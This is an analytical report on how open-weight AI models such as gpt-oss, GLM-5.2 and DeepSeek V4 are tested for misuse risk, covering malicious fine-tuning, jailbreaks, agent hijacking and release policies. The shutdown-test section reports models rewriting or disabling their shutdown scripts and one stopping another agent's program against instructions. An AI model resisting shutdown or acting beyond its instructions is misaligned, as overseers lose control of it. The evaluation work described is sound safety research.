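OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, and released it on 5 August. The worst-case study covered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the model's two sizes, which has about 117 billion weights.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They made a copy that almost never refused requests, and trained further copies to be as good as possible at biology or cyberattacks. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match, and OpenAI kept the modified copies private.

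The table shows the biology copy's results on four tests, according to Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's model card. Where the table gives two expert baselines, OpenAI calculated them in different ways.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below | about level |
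| Tacit knowledge | 63% or 80% | between the two | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% or 54% | below both | below | slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

The modified copy answered biology questions well but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified copies did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

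In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The modified copy scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code for flaws, but making that many on a live system would risk detection.

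The study also tested a safeguard that OpenAI had hoped would be harder to remove than refusals. Before training gpt-oss, the company filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This filtering apparently achieved little, although Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology.

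Wallace and colleagues admit they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they had no real, previously unknown software flaws to train on. The study also didn't cover attackers with more resources than it assumed. METR (2025), which reviewed the work, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

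### The outside review

OpenAI showed a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

Some of these changes improved the evidence. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version. It also added training data closer to that test and reported how much of the model's failure was due to refusals. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists 8.

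The review was narrow, though. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it asked METR about the method, not about whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

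METR's main unresolved complaint is about the threshold for rating a model as "high". It asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

This weakens the comparison with o3. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as "high" for biology. The modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold o3 was.

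### Judging a model against what is already available

OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to release because even the modified copies were below its "high" capability level in biology and cybersecurity, and because the model wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

The second reason has some merit. If attackers can already download a model that is about as capable, withholding a new one does little to stop them. This reason is stronger because the other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also open and nobody can recall them.

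One problem with this standard is that it changes as other developers release models, which happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1, and SecureBio found that a modified gpt-oss was generally better than R1 on biology tasks. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. In its own follow-up tests, OpenAI found that both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. These two Chinese models made it easier for OpenAI to argue that its own model added little to what was already available.

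OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models for biology in this comparison, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and thus overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on a shifting baseline and that the company applied it without external oversight. Suppose each new open-weight model scores four points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its model makes little difference, but after ten releases the best downloadable model is forty points better. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could raise open models to "high" or "critical" risk without any single large increase, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

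Rapid progress since then has made this warning more important. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the April 2026 jumps in cyber capability by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest AISI had seen. Open-weight models have followed within months. A model released in late 2026 could be much more dangerous than gpt-oss and still be no more dangerous than its competitors.

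OpenAI's first reason is stronger because it doesn't have this flaw. "High" is supposed to mean the same thing whatever other companies release. But the argument depends on a threshold that OpenAI hasn't published.

OpenAI was right to assume that refusals wouldn't last. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without the safeguards appeared after the release. But gpt-oss stays at level 3 because its tests haven't been shown to have changed the release, which level 4 requires. OpenAI postponed the launch to do more testing, but it didn't report changing the model or its release plans because of a result.

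### How many developers have followed

Very few developers had tested their models for the particular risks of open weights by the spring of 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. According to the review, developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which don't account for these risks. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches. Only one family had been tested using all four, and most had been tested using none.

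gpt-oss is the most likely candidate for that one family, given how OpenAI tested it. It can't be Meta's Muse Spark Open, because that model came out in October 2026.

The result doesn't mean that most developers test nothing, because a developer could run many ordinary safety tests and still do badly in this review. The review also counts minor and leading model families equally. Even so, one in 37 families is very low for a practice that OpenAI had publicly demonstrated in August 2025, eight months before the review period ended.

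Cost is part of the explanation. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to repeat the training on every rival model, and many open-weight developers are much smaller.

OpenAI could have learned most of this from a cheaper test. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a better browsing tool. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused and the extra training hardly mattered, so ordinary tests would have given nearly the same results. A small developer could test a copy that doesn't refuse, give it common tools, and publish the scores. This would be far better than reporting refusals alone, though it might miss more on a stronger model, where specialist training could matter more.

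### What Chinese developers have published

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its paper on R1 in *Nature*. The company ran public and in-house safety benchmarks, tested the model in several languages, and tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating was higher with DeepSeek's risk control system, but that system runs on the company's service and is not part of the model.

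These tests check whether R1 gives harmful answers. The paper acknowledges the bigger problem that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable, and that people could fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. But DeepSeek did not publish a measurement of how much a retrained R1 could help an attacker. The evaluation made DeepSeek more open, but R1 remains at level 1 (promised) for dangerous capability testing, based on the Chinese pledge that DeepSeek signed in 2024.

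Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting evaluations comparable to those for gpt-oss.

The RAND count doesn't cover China's newer flagship models, which were released too late for the review. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 to July and GLM-5.3 to August. Much of the public evidence about the GLM models' dangerous capabilities comes from organizations other than Z.ai, including Anthropic, Epoch AI and SaferAI.

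Z.ai has since written a framework for developers with Concordia AI (Tse and colleagues, November 2026). Three of its eight contributors are from Z.ai. The framework recommends that developers analyse the risks of an open-weight model before release, and consider who might misuse it, where people will run it, what it can do and how well society could cope. It also states that malicious fine-tuning can make open-weight models dangerous. This brings Z.ai to about level 2 (written down) for testing. However, the framework is general guidance for developers, not a report on any GLM model, and it appeared three months after GLM-5.3.

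Chinese developers may well test more than they publish. Detailed results on how much a model helps with biological weapons could be useful to an attacker, and a company might prefer to share them with its government. OpenAI keeps its thresholds private too. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek and Alibaba may have judged their own models safe, but outsiders would have to trust them. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes a new testing rule that could eventually make its results easier to check, but the policy doesn't reveal what the company tested before releasing its earlier models.

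## Tests of open models by governments and independent groups

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it published no results on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Twenty-two days later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had results on all three. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission because it could download the weights and run them on its own servers, as its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes.

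Outsiders who test a closed model depend on the developer, which can watch what they do and block it. Anyone with a model's weights can privately run any tests they can afford, and others can repeat those tests on exactly the same model. But testers usually get the weights when attackers do, so their results can't stop the release, though they can warn defenders and perhaps influence the developer's next model. Outsiders can test earlier only if the developer cooperates or launches a hosted version before releasing the weights. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones so far.

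### American and British government tests

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's most advanced models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

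Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also measured the models' cost and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which has much to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The US government clearly wanted American models to do better, which is a reason to look for confirmation from others. DeepSeek provided some when it rated R1's safety as only moderate without its service-side controls.

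CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models reported nothing about safeguards against misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) covers capability, censorship and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers capability and cost. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's nine benchmarks, two of which had non-public questions. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. CAISI's results made the model look less capable, and so probably less dangerous, than DeepSeek's own figures did.

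The GLM-5.2 assessment was broader. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Another test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the service-side safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests wouldn't hide what the models could do.

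| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The UK's AISI reached the same conclusion using its own set of 70 short tasks, which range from novice to expert level. It also tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

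AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so even a model that completed the attack might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about \$85 with either Claude model, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. An attacker may accept V4 Pro's lower success rate, because dozens of attempts with it cost less than one with Claude.

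The British result makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's result as political, although the two institutes are allies and sometimes work together. CAISI also reported findings favorable to Z.ai. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried on the model succeeded. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun ExploitBench, which is public. CAISI's hijacking and safeguard tests are private, so Z.ai can't check those results.

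The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Moonshot had launched the model on its own servers but wasn't due to release the weights until the end of the month. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes didn't name.

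An outside test is most useful before the weights are released, because the developer can still keep them private. But at that stage testers can presumably use the model only through the developer's service, where filters may block some of their requests and they cannot try retraining the model. A low score is therefore only mildly reassuring about the weights. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once it could download the weights.

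### Refusals and real danger

GLM-5.2 attracted private testers too. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose tasks it never refused, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. (The comparison of the two models' hacking skills is therefore incomplete.)

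In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. A model can refuse a request because its purpose is clearly criminal, but the technical work of building an exploit looks much the same whether a criminal or a defender asks for it. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to this kind, which would explain why its results seem to contradict CAISI's results on the malicious requests. AISI's testers also met few refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

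In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their service-side safeguards on, including any classifiers, and ran GLM-5.2 without added safeguards. This is the right way to compare what each release makes possible, because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters. But the results are a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model, since some of the American models' advantage may come from their filters.

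CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gave long but wrong instructions would therefore look dangerous on this test. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did and fewer than the other Chinese models.

A high refusal rate wouldn't protect an open-weight model for long, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI didn't test copies with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Capability scores are therefore a better guide than refusal rates to what a determined attacker could do. Refusal rates are mainly useful for judging the risk of casual misuse.

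The security company Irregular focused on capability. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it tested a self-hosted copy of the model on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, where it solved three that involved multi-step attacks and a new approach after the first one failed.

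None of these tests of GLM-5.2 appears to have included the malicious retraining that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. RAND's criticism that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models therefore also applies to outside testers. The cost of retraining is an obstacle for them too, and they would have to keep the retrained copy secure.

### DeepSeek and the shutdown tests

In November 2026, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had paid for. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

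In the best-known result, from the loss-of-control tests, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download the weights and add no protection of their own.

Concordia urges caution about its shutdown results because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may do what the scenario seems to call for, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Editing a shutdown script in a test environment is also far short of escaping human control, and Concordia found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

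Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, within ten days of its release and got a similar figure. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. This suggests that the model disabled the software mostly to finish its task and gave too little weight to an unstated instruction. But explicit instructions don't always work. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory after being told to leave the program alone.

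Concordia found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best closed and open models in all five areas of misuse. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. The August version was much safer than the April one, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology.

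DeepSeek agreed not to review, revise or veto Concordia's findings, and the two fixed the fee in advance. These terms gave Concordia more independence than METR had when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, since METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But Concordia has ties to AI developers. It advises them, wrote its open-weight framework with staff from Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models, and presumably wants more commissions. Still, a firm trying to please its client probably wouldn't have put the 40% figure among its key findings.

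The test has two bigger weaknesses. Concordia only sent prompts to the model and examined the responses (black-box testing), so it didn't measure what V4 Pro could do after malicious retraining. It also published its results about three months after the model's release. Even so, a developer that pays for dangerous capability tests and lets the tester publish the results has carried out the practice. V4 Pro's August version is at level 3 for testing, whereas R1 was at level 1. GLM-5.2 gets no credit for CAISI's work because Z.ai had no part in it.

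Concordia also tests models without being paid to. Its monitoring platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Regular tests can show trends that a single evaluation cannot. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating.

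### China's official ratings

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

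CAICT anonymised most of the results it has reported, and readers can learn very little about any one company from the totals. Only four models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk, but DeepSeek and Zhipu could have received almost any result. Customers can't use anonymised ratings to avoid the worst models, and a developer with a bad rating faces no public pressure to fix the problem.

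CAICT probably grants anonymity because it needs the companies' cooperation. It recruits participants through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the consortium behind China's 2024 safety pledge, and companies might stay away if a bad result could embarrass them. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise results. Certificates give companies a reason to take part, but they also mean the public may hear mainly about the models that did well.

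The ratings also cover a different kind of safety. The July 2025 tests covered models that write code, and the 2026 round includes tests of AI smartphones and of platforms for developing models. In another test, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", which they called a content security risk. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce it. This test is closer to Western jailbreak tests, but it measures bad answers, not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

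CAICT and CAISI both have conflicts of interest. CAISI works for a US government that wants Chinese models to look unsafe, and CAICT works for a Chinese ministry that also promotes the industry CAICT rates. The critical findings about DeepSeek from Concordia and Fangcun are therefore especially useful, because both are Chinese groups with no obvious reason to make a Chinese model look bad.

### Did the tests change any models?

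No outside test has clearly led a developer to change or delay an open-weight model. The closest case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights and gave only selected security partners access to the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

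CAISI had published its criticism of GLM-5.2 the month before, which may have influenced Z.ai's decision to wait for a test, but the new model's scores are a simpler explanation. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and in the company's tests it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Waiting for a test also doesn't show that Z.ai changed the model because of the result, and Anthropic's researchers could still easily get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in September.

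DeepSeek's case is similar. The American research group FAR.AI found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in an earlier stress test (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*), and Concordia later found the August version much safer than the April one. DeepSeek may have responded to outside criticism, or it may simply have improved its training. On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a policy that requires it to test models without external guardrails before releasing their weights (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). That would address the gap between the 40% and 12% results. But the 12-page policy includes new approval procedures and probably took more than a week to write, so DeepSeek more likely planned the test and the policy together than wrote the policy in response to the report.

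In November 2026, Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, to test its Hy4 model before release, Stan reports. The firms could have found a problem while Tencent still had time to fix it, unlike CAISI with GLM-5.2 or Concordia with V4 Pro.

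## Deciding whether to release the weights

Testing an open-weight model before release, as Tencent did with Hy4, is worthwhile only if the developer might act on a bad result. A closed developer can withdraw a model if it discovers a danger after launch, but an open-weight developer has to discover the danger before publishing the weights.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing the model would lead to serious harm, and $q$ the probability that a few more weeks of testing would reveal the danger. Let $H$ be the harm that the developer would then prevent by not releasing the model, and $D$ the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

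$$pqH > D.$$

The comparison is useful even though nobody knows the real values. For a hosted model, $H$ is fairly small because the developer could withdraw the model once harm began. For published weights, $H$ includes any harm people would do with the copies for years afterwards, so an open-weight developer should wait in many cases where a closed one could reasonably launch. $H$ is smaller if people can already download something just as dangerous. Waiting achieves nothing if the developer doesn't use the delay to test anything, because $q$ is then zero.

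DeepSeek's *Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* of 3 December 2026 made the release of its strongest models conditional. In an earlier document about how it trains its models, DeepSeek had written that "we publicly release all model weights".

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek still plans to publish weights, arguing that this speeds up research, helps the economy and lets outsiders examine its models. A detailed account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), lists two more reasons: users can keep their data on their own machines, and defenders can adapt an open model to their needs instead of relying entirely on closed systems.

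The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. For each risk, DeepSeek first tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Testing what a model tends to do is more useful for assessing loss of control than for assessing cyberattacks. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. A business that downloads a model to manage its accounts doesn't want it to deceive anyone, and will probably keep whatever tendencies DeepSeek trained into it. But someone planning a cyberattack already intends harm, and can retrain a model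 that is reluctant to help.

The available safeguards depend on how people get the model, so DeepSeek now approves the hosted service and the weights separately. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the hosted service's filters. Concordia's shutdown tests showed how much testing without filters can matter for a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's test is still weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

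DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models accessible through an API. The result determines which of three tiers the candidate falls into.

| Tier | How the candidate compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | weaker than the strongest open-weight model | the standard safety assessment |
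| L2 | at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | a red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | at least as strong as the leading closed models | a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each risk area, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be the strongest in one dangerous subject. If a model reaches L3 in any area, the L3 rule applies to its weights.

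A red-line analysis estimates how close the remaining risk is to a level that the developer considers intolerable. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is the first clear sign that the framework has influenced the rules of a leading Chinese commercial developer.

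At L2, DeepSeek must give priority to safeguards that still work after release. This favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding a filter to the website. DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead, and could pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

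DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. The committee is a broader group than the two executives who decide at Meta, but its regular members all come from inside DeepSeek, and the model and product teams have obvious reasons to want a launch.

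DeepSeek also promises to confirm in future model cards that it assessed the model under the policy. Each confirmation must name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for the release decision. Readers should then be able to see, for each model, whether DeepSeek is applying its rules.

After release, DeepSeek can do much less. It plans to monitor public reports and research about its models and to take complaints through a published contact address. The policy also relies on licence and acceptable use terms that cover the four risks. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use the software. Any ban on misuse would have to come from separate terms, and DeepSeek would struggle to enforce them.

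### Why the tiers can drift

The tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. An invented example shows how. Suppose that DeepSeek measures cyberattack ability on a scale from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A candidate with score $s$ is then in

- L1 if $s < 60$
- L2 if $60 \le s < 80$
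- L3 if $s \ge 80$.

Three candidates that score 55, 65 and 82 fall into L1, L2 and L3. DeepSeek completes the L2 steps for the model that scored 65 and publishes its weights. The best open-weight model now scores 65, so L1 covers everything below 65. A week earlier, a model that scores 63 would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Now it needs only the standard assessment, although it is just as useful to an attacker.

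The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. If a closed developer launches a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model, which scores 82, drops from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin before publishing it.

DeepSeek's competitors can also raise its L1 ceiling. If Moonshot skipped red-line analysis and published a model that scored 75, DeepSeek could publish a model that scored 74 as L1. Under a rule like this, the least cautious developer of strong open models determines how capable a model everybody else can release without special scrutiny.

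Some of this drift is reasonable. Once a model that scores 75 is available for download, keeping one that scores 74 private prevents little harm, which is essentially OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss. The moving ceiling also makes the policy easier for DeepSeek to keep, because a company that had to hold back its model while every rival published a better one might abandon its rules.

But a model with a lower score can still add considerable danger. On the British government's network test, DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank below GLM-5.2, in L1, but its attempts cost so much less that some attackers might still prefer it. Two models with the same total score may also succeed at different tasks, in which case releasing the second gives attackers abilities that the first didn't.

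Measurement errors also matter, but some would make the policy stricter. Closed models may refuse many cyber tasks, as SaferAI found with Claude, so DeepSeek could easily underestimate them. It would then set the L3 boundary too low and treat some of its own models more strictly than the rule intends. The dangerous mistake is to underestimate the candidate model, because if it refuses half the tasks in a test, its score might put it in L1 even though a copy retrained not to refuse would belong in L2.

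### Whether the red lines would stop the drift

A red line could solve this problem, because it marks a level of danger that doesn't change with what other companies release. If the red line in the invented example were a score of 70, DeepSeek could release a model that scored 69 but not one that scored 72, even if the best closed model had reached 95.

This only works if someone carries out the analysis. DeepSeek requires it at L2 and L3, so DeepSeek can't easily push the ceiling past the red line by itself. It doesn't require the analysis at L1. If another developer has already published a model that scores 75, a DeepSeek model that scores 72 falls in L1, and DeepSeek doesn't have to check it against the red line. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk could still stop the release.

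One part of the policy does address the drift. 程 explains that when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it has to record how likely and severe the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. The marginal contribution is the danger that one release adds. The cumulative contribution presumably counts how several releases add up, which an assessor would need to know to notice a series of small steps towards the red line.

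The weakness is that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, with no fixed limits, to turn these records into a decision. If the committee had approved a model that scored 65 in March and one that scored 67 in May, it would tend to approve a 69 next, because little would have changed since the last decision and a refusal would imply that the earlier approvals were close to a mistake. A fixed limit of 70 would be crude, but it would be hard to argue for an exception.

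Fixed numbers also have problems. Meta's 75% threshold depends on tests that will become outdated, and experts can consider things a benchmark leaves out, such as a new way to combine the model with hacking tools. Judgement might therefore be the better method if outsiders could read the reasoning, because they could compare one decision with the next and notice if the standard slipped. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis, and it has to record the safety margin required for an L3 model only in its internal records. The public will have to rely on the summary in the model card.

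The red lines are therefore a formal limit on release, but probably a weak one in practice. They would be most likely to stop a release after a large jump in capability, such as a model that can suddenly carry out complete attacks by itself, and less likely to do so if capability rose gradually over ten releases.

DeepSeek hasn't yet held back a model under the policy, and the policy might not have affected its recent flagship much. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own tests had given the same result, the model would have been rated L1 in every area. DeepSeek would have had to test it without filters, approve the weights separately and add the new statement to the model card, but it wouldn't have needed a red-line analysis. The stricter rules apply once a DeepSeek model matches the strongest open model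 in at least one dangerous area.

That is also when the company will give up the most by following them, because it will have a model that could take the lead. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For now, DeepSeek's framework is at level 2 (written down). It would reach level 4 if, for example, DeepSeek offered a model on its hosted service, kept the weights private and gave its test results as the reason.

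### MiniMax's delayed release of M4

On the day DeepSeek published its policy, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched its new flagship model, M4, through its API and coding product but delayed publishing the weights. It plans to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

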